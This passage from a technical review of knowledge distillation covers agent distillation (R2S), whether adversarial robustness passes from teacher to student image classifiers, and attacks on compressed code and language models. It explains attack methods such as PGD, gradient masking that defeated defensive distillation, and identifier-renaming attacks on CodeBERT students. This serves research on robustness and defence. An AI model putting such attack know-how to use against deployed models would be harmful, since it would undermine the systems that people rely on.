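| ALFWorld | 814 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 689 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 682 | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

With earlier turns included, teacher takeovers also did better than the student in 11 of 12 combinations of models and environment. So the teacher could generally still recover from the situations the student had got into.

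However, most takeovers failed. The last column also makes the teacher look better, because it counts the best of eight attempts. A teacher that succeeds on only 7% of attempts could still rescue 44% of failures, since 1 − 0.93⁸ = 0.44. When the same teacher started held-out tasks from the beginning, it succeeded on 63% of them in ALFWorld and 34% in WebShop. The comparison is rough, because those figures come from other tasks and a lower sampling temperature, and a takeover has fewer turns left. But the student's early mistakes may well have made the tasks harder. A better baseline would be the teacher continuing its own runs from the same turn. The experiment does support Zhao and Yu's claim, which is only that compounding error is an incomplete explanation.

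Their explanation is that the teacher scores each token without seeing how the run ends. Looking in one more cupboard is reasonable in itself, but it uses one of 30 turns. Reinforcement learning would penalise the delay if the run failed, but the distillation loss does not.

To test this, they had the teacher score the student's text twice, with and without a successful takeover in the context. Including the takeover lowered the probability the teacher gave to hedging words such as "maybe" by 8 to 13%, and to searching words such as "check" by 6 to 17%. The probability of the rest of the student's reasoning fell by 4 to 5%, and that of the action tokens hardly changed. These shifts are modest, and hindsight may explain part of them. For example, if the takeover reveals which cupboard holds the mug, further searching looks wasteful, even though the student had no way of knowing where the mug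 was.

### Repairing the teacher's scores

Zhao and Yu's remedy, Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), retrains the teacher before it scores anything for the student:

1. Find the situations of greatest disagreement in the undistilled student's runs, and have the teacher take over eight times from each.
2. Keep the situations in which enough takeovers pass a check, such as a vote among them or a language model's verdict, and choose the shortest takeover that passes.
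3. Put that takeover in the original teacher's context, and record its scores for the rest of the student's run.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without seeing the takeover.
5. Freeze the copy and use it as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

The table shows results for the same pair of models, in percent. Success rates on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are averages over familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task, while the percentages of runs that ran out of turns cover only familiar kinds.

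| | ALFWorld: success | Out of turns | WebShop: success | Out of turns | ScienceWorld: success | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher acting alone | 63.1 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 56.7 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| Student before | 43.4 | 55.0 | 33.7 | 56.7 | 28.0 | 38.6 |
| Ordinary on-policy student | 65.8 | 34.3 | 34.6 | 55.9 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| R2S student | 81.9 | 19.5 | 55.9 | 27.5 | 47.8 | 17.1 |

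R2S produced the best student in all twelve combinations. Its students also succeeded more often on unfamiliar tasks, so hindsight about particular mugs can't fully explain their advantage.

But the table also suggests a simpler explanation than short-sighted scoring. When the original teacher acts on its own, it runs out of turns about as often as the student distilled from it in the ordinary way. The student may have copied the teacher's slowness, in which case ordinary distillation worked as intended. R2S can improve on that teacher because it selects takeovers that succeeded quickly. In a control experiment, Zhao and Yu fine-tuned the teacher on the selected takeovers and then distilled it in the ordinary way. The student reached 76.8% on ALFWorld, 46.7% on WebShop and 41.0% on ScienceWorld, achieving between half and two thirds of the gain from R2S. The rest of the gain appears to come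 from using the takeovers to rescore the student's text.

R2S also does not depend on a larger model's knowledge. When the 4-billion-parameter model served as its own teacher, R2S raised the model's ALFWorld score from 43.4% to 72.7%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 49.9%.

Zhao and Yu say that the repair needs no task reward, but this is doubtful for some of their main results. On ALFWorld, the vote counted only takeovers that ended before the turn limit, which in their version of the environment happens only when a run succeeds. On ScienceWorld, the vote used the environment's completion message. A separate test is more convincing because a language model judged whole runs without seeing the reward or the completion message. The students in that test scored 82.6% and 50.3%.

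R2S used 19,200 takeovers for each combination of teacher, student and environment, while ordinary training on ALFWorld used 2,400 attempts by the student. R2S also requires an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state, which rules out many real tasks.

### Separating the causes of a long-task gap

A student can fall behind its teacher on long tasks for at least three reasons. It may be worse at each step, even in situations the teacher would have reached. Its errors may grow, because one mistake makes all the later steps harder. It may also never have learned how to recover from a mistake, even when recovery is still possible.

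Lower skill alone makes the gap between student and teacher widen as tasks get longer. This happens, for example, if the teacher gets each step right with probability 0.99, the student with probability 0.98, and any mistake ends the task.

| Steps | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

The student's error rate never rises here, so a widening gap between student and teacher does not prove that errors compound. A better check is to divide −ln(success rate) by the number of steps. For tasks of similar difficulty per step, the result stays constant as tasks get longer if the two models differ only in skill, and it rises if the student's error rate grows during the task.

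These studies report success by benchmark rather than by task length, but Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the check. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 72.4% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, averaging 17.0 turns per run, and 16.5% of tasks labelled hard, averaging 28.4. If every failed run used all 30 turns, the teacher's successes took about 12 turns on the unseen tasks and 20 on the hard ones. The ordinary on-policy student had 50% of the teacher's success rate on the unseen tasks and 38% on the hard ones. If the student fell behind by the same proportion each turn, 50% after 12 turns would become about 31% after 20, so these figures show no sign of growing errors. However, the hard tasks may differ in more than length.

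Swapping the models partway through a run gives more direct evidence. If the teacher takes over from the student and fails much more often than it does from its own position at the same turn, the student's mistakes have done lasting damage. If the teacher does about as well, the position was still good, and the student lacked either ordinary skill or the ability to recover from mistakes. Having the student take over from the teacher can distinguish the two. If the student does badly even from a position without mistakes, that suggests it lacks ordinary skill. If it does well there but badly after its own repairable mistakes, that suggests it can't recover.

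Zhao and Yu ran only the first swap and did not use the teacher's own positions as a baseline. Their student had not yet been distilled, so their result describes the situations in which training starts and doesn't show which failures remain afterwards.

Wu and colleagues tested recovery by stopping an agent partway through each task and continuing from the same saved state with and without their recovery controller. The controller raised the same agent's final score from 48.6% to 53.7%. That agent was not a distilled copy, so a lack of recovery behaviour on long tasks need not come from distillation.

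## Does resistance to adversarial inputs pass from teacher to student?

A student can inherit some of its teacher's resistance to adversarial inputs if developers attack the student during training, but ordinary cloning doesn't reliably pass it on. A more robust teacher can even produce a less robust student. The clearest measurements come from image classifiers, where researchers can set an exact numerical limit on how much an attacker changes an image. Such a limit is hard to set for changes like rewording a sentence.

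### How attacks and adversarial training work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. For images, the usual rule lets the attacker change the red, green and blue levels of each pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly set ε to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

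Such small changes can do a lot of damage, even to a model that copes well with random noise, because the attacker can make them all shift the output in the same direction. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random changes of 8/255 typically move the total by about 0.02, since most cancel out. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the total moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

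For a neural network, the standard way to find harmful changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). It nudges every number in the direction that raises the model's loss, pulls back any number that has left its allowed range, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(y, f(x + δ)) ]

Here f is the model with weights θ, x is an image with correct label y, δ is the attacker's change, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes the cross-entropy CE, and the developers then adjust θ to lower it. PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

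Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. AutoAttack, the usual choice, runs several strong attacks, including one that needs no gradients, and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

### An early defence that failed

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to get a robust student from a teacher that was not robust. They trained the teacher at a high temperature, trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's probabilities at that temperature, and then ran the student at a temperature of 1. This method, called defensive distillation, cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to below 0.5%.

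Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then broke the defence with attacks that succeeded every time, whether or not the network was distilled. Earlier attacks had failed because the student was trained at a high temperature but used at a temperature of 1. Suppose the student's raw score for the right class exceeds that for a wrong class by 40. At a training temperature of 20, the gap shrinks to 2 and the right class gets a probability of 88%. At a temperature of 1, the gap stays at 40 and the wrong class gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The computer rounds the right class's probability to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes, so attacks that follow the gradient fail. Distillation had not removed the adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner found them by working with the raw scores.

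### Matching the teacher on attacked images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student could inherit a large amount of robustness from a robust teacher even when it trained only on unaltered images. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, reported that standard distillation fails to preserve the teacher's robustness. These findings are partly compatible, because a student can inherit a good deal of robustness and still be much less robust than its teacher.

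Ordinary cloning leaves the student free to change its answer just beside a training image. Robust distillation penalises this. With T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's, the two aims are

ordinary: min E[ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) ]

robust: min E[ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) ], where δ is an attack on the student

Suppose a teacher assigns a picture probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the student assigns the same probabilities, its ordinary loss is zero. If an attack can change the student's probabilities to 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", its robust loss is 1.03. Many methods add a loss on the true labels, and some also compute the teacher's target on the altered image.

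Running the attack during training adds computation to every step. Shao and colleagues avoided the attack by training the student to match the teacher's gradients with respect to the input, much as TaSIL matches a controller's derivatives. But methods that drop the attack from training generally lose some robustness, according to Lee and Chung (2025) in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*.

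### Robust teachers that fail

In the same study, Lee and Chung distilled publicly released robust networks into an 18-layer student, ResNet-18. Their control was a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output under attack. They classed a teacher as "effective" if its students, averaged over recent distillation methods, were more robust than the control.

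The table shows four of these teachers, named after their lead authors, with one distillation method, RSLAD. Robust accuracies are percentages under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the control scored 46.5.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student minus control | Student's drop late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (effective) | 56.9 | 52.2 | +5.8 | 0.2 |
| Rebuffi (effective) | 64.2 | 50.9 | +4.5 | 0.2 |
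| Bartoldson (ineffective) | 73.7 | 44.1 | −2.4 | 5.4 |
| Gowal (ineffective) | 63.4 | 41.1 | −5.4 | 7.0 |

The least robust teacher produced the best student, while the most robust teacher produced a student that did worse than one trained without a teacher. Rebuffi's network is much larger than Gowal's and still produces a far better student, which counts against an older explanation that a small student can't imitate a very large teacher.

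The last column shows the drop from the best PGD accuracy to the final one. This drop measures robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on training images. Students of the ineffective teachers overfitted, but students of the effective teachers hardly did.

Lee and Chung traced the overfitting to the teacher's confidence. On images altered to fool the student, the ineffective teachers still gave the right answer with high confidence, while the effective teachers were less confident but could still be correct. To test whether confidence itself does harm, they mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of Rebuffi's network. This made the targets more confident and no less accurate, but the students' answers under attack varied more with their training data. Across teachers and mixtures, students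 whose answers varied more in this way also overfitted more.

### When an attack on the student also moves the teacher

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transferability. Lee and Chung count a training image as transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's output closer to where an attack on the teacher itself would move it than to the original output:

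KL(T(x + δₛ) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δₛ) ‖ T(x + δₜ))

Here δₛ is the attack on the student and δₜ is the attack on the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on the original picture and 0.55 under its own worst attack. If the attack on the student lowers the teacher's probability only to 0.97, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.47, so the image isn't transferable. If it lowers the probability to 0.65, the left side is 0.97 and the right side is 0.02, so the image is transferable.

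With the effective teachers, 98% (Chen) and 68% (Rebuffi) of training images were transferable, compared with 20% (Bartoldson) and 15% (Gowal) with the ineffective ones. The gap is partly due to robustness, because a teacher that resists attacks well also tends to be unaffected by attacks made for a weak student. Its target for the student is then close to the bare label, and the student loses the extra information that makes a teacher useful.

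The researchers' remedy, SAAD, keeps every image but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. In the example, the entropy is 0.13 when the teacher's probability is 0.97 and 0.65 when it is 0.65, so the transferable image counts nearly five times as much as the other. These weights add almost no computation, and they replace the exact test, which would require attacking the large teacher.

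The table compares SAAD with IGDM, the distillation method it builds on, in AutoAttack accuracy.

| Data and student | Teacher | No teacher (TRADES) | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bartoldson | 46.5 | 44.9 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gowal | 46.5 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Bartoldson | 46.5 | 43.6 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Gowal | 46.5 | 44.8 | 48.3 |
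| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Wang | 22.3 | 24.8 | 27.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Wang | 13.3 | 22.5 | 23.4 |

SAAD's weighting made harmful teachers useful. With a teacher that was already effective, a larger network by Chen, there was little to improve, and SAAD scored 52.7 against 52.6 for IGDM. A developer who simply chose that weaker teacher would therefore get a more robust CIFAR-10 student than one who used SAAD with the strongest teacher.

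Defensive distillation had seemed robust because it hid gradients, so attacks that don't use gradients are an important check on SAAD. On three such attacks, a student trained from Gowal's network with SAAD scored between 55% and 60%, compared with 50% to 54% for one trained with IGDM. The SAAD student scored higher on all three than on AutoAttack, so there is no sign that hidden gradients inflated the result.

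### Images the student cannot learn

Low transferability is a trait of failing teachers, but it doesn't explain where their harmful confidence comes from. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proposes that the harm comes from a particular group of training images.

In the first experiment, the teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. The researchers adversarially trained the teacher for 200 epochs and saved two checkpoints: the one with the highest robust accuracy on test images, usually from epoch 100 to 120, and the final, overfitted one. They then distilled each checkpoint into a new ResNet-18. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, distilling from the best checkpoint reduced overfitting in the student, while distilling from the final checkpoint increased it.

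To find the images responsible, they trained 60 ResNet-18 models, with six training methods and ten random seeds, and used each at its most robust point in training. They call a training image unlearnable if all 60 models get it wrong under attack. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, 5,217 were unlearnable, and all 60 models got 21,899 right.

The proposed mechanism follows from the gradient, which pushes the student's raw score by the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose the student can find no robust feature in an image and gives the right class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives it 0.5, there is no push. If the teacher gives it 0.999, the push is 0.499, almost the 0.5 that the bare label would produce, and it continues until the student matches the teacher. The student can only do that by memorising accidental details of that image. An attacker can then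 add those details to other images, including ones the student had learned properly.

Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network and artificial images in which one patch holds a robust feature and the other patches hold random noise. Most training images carry a feature that the student can represent, and a few carry one that it can't. The student learns the first feature whatever the teacher does. Its error under attack on new images of the learnable kind approaches zero if the teacher is undecided on the few unlearnable images, but is at least about one half if the teacher is confident on them. The confident teacher makes no mistakes and is unsuitable only for this particular student.

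The proof makes memorising noise easier than it would be in practice, because it lets the attacker alter only the patch with the feature during training. The allowed change is larger than the typical noise, so an attacker who could also alter the noise patches might erase much of what the student had memorised. The theory also doesn't quite fit the experiment with two checkpoints. The last checkpoint has the student's own architecture, so its confidence can't come from features the student is unable to represent. It had presumably memorised the images itself. Harmful confidence on these images is therefore the better-supported part of the explanation, and a gap in capacity may be just one source of it.

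Results on real photographs matched the theory's prediction. The researchers built training sets from CIFAR-10, replacing between 0% and 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell for ordinary adversarial training and for students of Gowal's network. It stayed stable for students of Chen's network, and those students never fitted all their training images.

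A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy could miss this loss of robustness. In one comparison without a teacher, the best checkpoint classified 10% of test images correctly under attack that the last checkpoint did not. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of those images correctly when they were unaltered.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The explanation suggests a way to choose a teacher before distilling it. Developers can take an adversarially trained model of the same kind as the student and collect the training images that it gets wrong under attack. They then measure the average entropy of each candidate teacher's output on attacked versions of those images. The candidate with the highest average entropy should be the best teacher.

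Lee and Chung tested this on a wide range of public robust models. The teacher's entropy correlated strongly with the student's robust accuracy (r above 0.9), but the teacher's own robust accuracy was not a useful predictor. The table gives the student's robust accuracy for the same four teachers under different attack limits, with each teacher's entropy in brackets. The maximum entropy with ten classes is 2.30.

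| Limit ε | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.91) | Rebuffi (1.58) | Bartoldson (0.87) | Gowal (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 55.1 | 52.3 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 35.3 |

At the smallest limit, almost no images are unlearnable and the choice of teacher hardly matters. At limits of 4/255 and above, the students rank in the order of their teachers' entropy. This ranking can't establish that uncertainty on the unlearnable images is responsible, because a teacher that is uncertain on those images may be uncertain on all images. The experiment with mixed training sets is better evidence of this.

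The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of method. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher's entropy was 1.88 and 40.7% when it was 0.06. On unaltered images the averages were 85.1% and 84.3%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost no difference.

Keeping the best checkpoint rather than the last is easy to do, but on these figures it would close only about half of this gap. Under PGD, the two groups ended 12.5 points apart. The higher-scoring group had lost 0.5 points since its peak and the other had lost 7.2, so their peaks were about 6 points apart.

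### Robustness that can be proved

The scores so far are measured accuracies, which count the images on which particular attacks failed. Certified accuracy counts the images for which a verification program proved that no change within the limit can alter the model's correct answer. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Proving robustness is hard because checking every allowed change exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Interval bound propagation is a faster method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer, but these ranges can be far too wide. For example, a network that computes a = x and b = x and outputs a − b always outputs 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, however, interval arithmetic gives an output range of −2 to 2 because it treats a and b as if they varied separately.

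Certified training teaches a network to behave in ways that such methods can verify, which costs accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used distillation to recover some of it. The base method, CC-IBP, computes the loss from a mixture of two margins:

z = (1 − α) × z(attack) + α × z(bound)

A margin is the right class's raw score minus another class's score. The first is the margin under an actual attack, and the second is the lowest margin that interval arithmetic can't rule out. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and a larger α puts more weight on provability. De Palma adds a distillation term:

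R = Σ max{ (lowᵢ − tᵢ)², (highᵢ − tᵢ)² }

Here tᵢ is the teacher's i-th feature (a value that enters its last layer) on the unaltered image. The student's corresponding feature ranges from lowᵢ to highᵢ, and these endpoints mix attacked values and interval bounds in the same proportion α. The student has to keep the whole range close to tᵢ. So this method copies the teacher's internal values, which developers can't get from its answers alone.

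The teacher was an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255, distillation raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6%, accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.0% to 70.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. Gains were similar on two larger image datasets. At 8/255, only accuracy on unaltered images clearly improved.

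Under AutoAttack on the full test set, one of these students had 70.7% accuracy, slightly below its teacher's 73.3%. Yet on the first 500 test images, the verifier could certify 64.4% for the student and only 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher probably does resist most attacks, but the verifier couldn't prove it within the limit of ten minutes per image. The student's higher certified share comes from its certified training loss, while its accuracy and some of its measured robustness come from the teacher.

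De Palma also tested whether the teacher had to be robust. The table shows single runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent.

| Teacher and what the student matches | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 79.51 | 63.50 |
| Robust teacher, features | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| Robust teacher, outputs | 80.61 | 63.65 |
| Standard teacher, features | 81.48 | 62.52 |

A teacher with standard training raised its student's ordinary accuracy as much as the robust teacher did, but the student's certified accuracy fell below that of a student with no teacher. The student receives the teacher's features only for unaltered images, so the robust teacher must represent even those images more usefully. The comparison is a little uneven because the standard teacher's run used a smaller weight on the distillation term. Still, the two-point difference in certified accuracy is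 large compared with the variation between runs in the main experiment, where the 95% intervals extended about a quarter of a point either way.

Matching the robust teacher's outputs instead of its features added hardly anything to certified accuracy. A stronger teacher didn't help either. On Tiny-ImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture had 40.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.1% for the usual teacher, but its student's certified accuracy was lower, at 26.1% instead of 27.4%. This result is preliminary because the stronger teacher had trained for fewer epochs.

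### Suitable inputs and enough capacity

A robust teacher therefore seems necessary for passing on robustness, but the student also needs attacked images it can learn from. With Bartoldson's network as teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on only the 4,839 images they classed as transferable for that experiment. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.0%, close to the 44.4% of a student trained on all 50,000 images. But its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 80.7% compared with 84.3%, and a student trained on only the other 45,161 images still reached 43.1% under AutoAttack. This is why SAAD reduces the weight of the less useful images instead of discarding them.

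In the 2026 study, Lee and Chung found that correct labels on unlearnable images can contribute almost nothing to robustness. They shuffled the labels of all the unlearnable images and ran ordinary adversarial training. Robust test accuracy followed almost the same course as with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy dropped severely.

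Model capacity determines which images those are. The next table shows the number of training images that models of increasing size got wrong under attack, first for all 60 models of each architecture and then for students of two teachers.

| Student architecture | Missed by all 60 models | Missed by Chen's students | Missed by Gowal's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 11,926 | 13,357 |
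| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10,464 | 8,047 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 9,744 | 2,713 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 9,682 | 2,579 |

Larger networks can learn most of the images that smaller ones cannot. This is indirect evidence about robustness on new images, where size can have little effect. For example, MobileNetV2 has many more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, yet with SAAD it scored only 0.5 to 2 points lower on CIFAR-10.

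The middle columns also suggest a drawback to choosing an uncertain teacher. Students of Chen's network miss nearly 10,000 training images regardless of the student's size, probably because the teacher's predictions for those images are uncertain too. This uncertainty protects a small student, but a large one might learn many of the same images robustly from a more confident teacher. The best teacher for ResNet-18 therefore isn't necessarily the best for a network several times its size.

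## Do compressed language and code models hold up when inputs are reworded or shifted?

Some compressed models hold up, but others' scores drop far more than their teachers' do, even when student and teacher score almost the same on ordinary inputs. The clearest drops are in small models that classify code. Researchers have reported a much larger drop in language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but part of it may come from responses that never reached an answer.

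### Tests that leave the right answer unchanged

Testers change text in ways that they know don't affect the correct answer, because they can't limit the changes numerically as they do with images. Suppose a function copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length, and a model labels the function vulnerable. A tester then renames one variable from "buffer" to "notes", which doesn't affect what the program does. If the model now labels the function safe, one of its two answers must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

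Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it is useful when nobody has a list of right answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version for models that write database queries. The tester rewords a request, runs the model's queries for both wordings, and checks that they return the same result.

A model can also pass such a test by never changing its answer, for example by labeling every function safe. Some testers therefore also make changes that should alter the output. For instance, they change what a piece of code does and check that the model's summary changes too.

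Mathematics problems allow both kinds of change. For example, the answer to "A shop sells 3 boxes of 12 eggs. How many eggs does it sell?" is 36. Rewording the question, or adding that the shop opened 5 years ago, doesn't change the answer. Changing 3 boxes to 4 makes it 48, which can expose a model that has memorised the original. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of training models against distracting text, reports accuracy on reworked competition problems and the drop in accuracy when distractors are added.

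The choice of measure matters when the student starts out weaker. If a teacher falls from 90% to 80% and its student from 60% to 52%, the student loses fewer points but a larger share of its original score (13% against 11%). *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers, lists the lack of standard metrics among the field's weaknesses.

### Renamed variables and the 285% figure

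*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) compared two code models with their distilled students on clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code are equivalent) and vulnerability prediction. The teachers were CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters and takes up 476 MB, and GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also learned during pretraining how data flows through a program.

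The students came from Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH, three methods that search for a small architecture and then train it on the teacher's probabilities. Compressor, for example, shrinks CodeBERT to 3 MB. On unaltered code, most students scored within 3 percentage points of their teachers.

Awal and colleagues then attacked the teachers and the AVATAR and MORPH students by renaming identifiers, such as variables. They used three methods to search for names that changed a model's answer, all relying only on the model's outputs. They counted only code that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

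The largest gap was on clone detection, where an attack called ALERT changed 16.9% of CodeBERT's correct answers and 48.6% of those of its AVATAR student. The paper's abstract gives the student's worst-case performance drop as up to 285% greater than the teacher's, which would make it nearly four times as large. But the student's rate here is 2.9 times the teacher's, and the body of the paper gives about three times, so the 285% appears to be a ratio written as a percentage. The increase is about 188%.

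That is still a severe loss. Combined with ordinary accuracy, these rates imply that the teacher would be right on about 80% of all test pairs under attack and the student on about 48%. That gap is about 32 points, compared with 3.6 on unaltered pairs.

This was the worst case, and the gaps were small for GraphCodeBERT and for vulnerability prediction. On clone detection, a MORPH student resisted two of the three attacks better than its teacher, and an AVATAR student resisted one better. The attacks search for each model's weak points, so the results don't show how often ordinary renaming would cause an error.

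MORPH, described in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), is meant to produce robust student models. It searches for architectures with high accuracy, low memory use, little computation and few "prediction flips", which are answers that change after a harmless edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Training every candidate would take too long, so MORPH trains a sample of them and uses the results to predict the accuracy and flips of the rest.

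MORPH also distils the teacher's outputs on altered code and assumes they are correct, so when an alteration causes the teacher to make a mistake, the student is trained to repeat it. MORPH's students were generally less vulnerable to attack than AVATAR's, but on vulnerability prediction with GraphCodeBERT they were more vulnerable to all three attacks. This is possibly because a synonym chosen in advance is easier for a model to handle than a name found by searching for its weaknesses, much as random noise is easier for an image classifier than an attack.

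None of these results separates the effect of imitation from that of size. AVATAR and MORPH students have hidden layers at most a third as wide as the teacher's. They can also have a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), with a vocabulary as small as 1,000 entries. A new variable name could therefore disturb the student's input more than the teacher's, whatever the training method. Separating the two effects would require comparing the students with models of the same design trained without the teacher. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) made that comparison for ordinary performance, with students of 0.6 to 124 million parameters, and the distilled ones did better. Imitation helped there, so it may not have caused the loss under attack.

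### What the 62% figure measures

The second headline figure comes from MetaCompress, a testing framework that Awal and colleagues propose in the same paper. Unlike most metamorphic tests, it doesn't alter the input. It runs the teacher and student on the same unaltered code and checks four relations between their outputs:

- They give the same top answer.
- The KL divergence between their probabilities is at most 0.5.
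- Where the teacher is at least 90% confident, the student gives the same answer and is also at least 90% confident.
- When the inputs are grouped by the teacher's confidence, both models have similar accuracy in each group.

The AVATAR student of GraphCodeBERT broke the third relation 62% of the time on vulnerability prediction. A student that gives the teacher's answer with 89% confidence still breaks this relation, so the 62% doesn't measure how often the student and teacher gave different answers.

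The table shows results for the AVATAR students, in percent. The fifth column gives the calculated rate at which two models with these accuracies would disagree if their errors were unrelated.

| Task and model | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Different answers | Different answers if errors were unrelated | Confident answers not preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT | 96.7 | 93.1 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
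| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 96.5 | 93.6 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 61.7 | 60.6 | 29 | 48 | teacher never confident |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 60.8 | 59.3 | 36 | 48 | 62 |

On clone detection, the students agree with their teachers 93% of the time, but they would agree 90 or 91% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. On vulnerability prediction, they disagree much more often, but the teachers are not much more accurate than random guessing. If GraphCodeBERT's confident answers are hardly more accurate than its others, a less confident student is an improvement.

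Wang cites both headline figures as evidence of how differently distilled models behave when code is transformed without changing what it does, but only the 285% figure involves transformed code.

### A reported collapse in distilled reasoning models

In language models too, gains on familiar data do not necessarily extend to other data. Wang cites earlier work that found this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

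In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report a far more dramatic result, which they call distillation-induced robustness collapse. They ran 46 tests on 121 language models. The adversarial tests, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, contain short classification questions altered to mislead a model, for instance by swapping words or adding distracting phrases. In another test, models judge whether the sentiment of a text is positive or negative after it has been rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or a tweet, or had typing errors added.

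Scores in the table are out of 100. "R1 student" means a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, the last column shows security scores for code the model writes.

| Model | Adversarial questions | Restyled texts | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 70.0 |
| R1 student, Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.6 | 10.0 | 60.5 |
| R1 student, Qwen, 14B | 7.9 | 30.5 | 67.7 |
| R1 student, Qwen3, 8B | 65.6 | 86.4 | 54.4 |
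| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.2 | 86.2 | 77.1 |

The collapse is the fall from 56.9 to 2.6 between the first two rows. Both models have 8 billion parameters and the same architecture, so size can't explain it, but training data could. The student learned from many of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and another Llama model fine-tuned on as many traces from a different source might have fallen as far.

The scores are also suspiciously low. Four of the five kinds of adversarial question have two possible answers and the fifth has three, so random guessing would score about 47. Examples chosen to mislead could push a fragile model below that, but a score of 2.6 means the model failed almost every question. The score of 10.0 on restyled texts is even harder to explain by fragility, because those changes aren't designed to make the model choose the wrong answer.

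A likelier explanation is that many responses contained no answer that the test could score. Deniz and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and R1 students write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may run out of space before giving a label. The temperature was also set to 0, which means the model always picks the most probable token and can get stuck repeating itself. A second judge model rescored the whole suite with nearly the same results, but this doesn't rule out missing answers, because a second judge can't recover them either.

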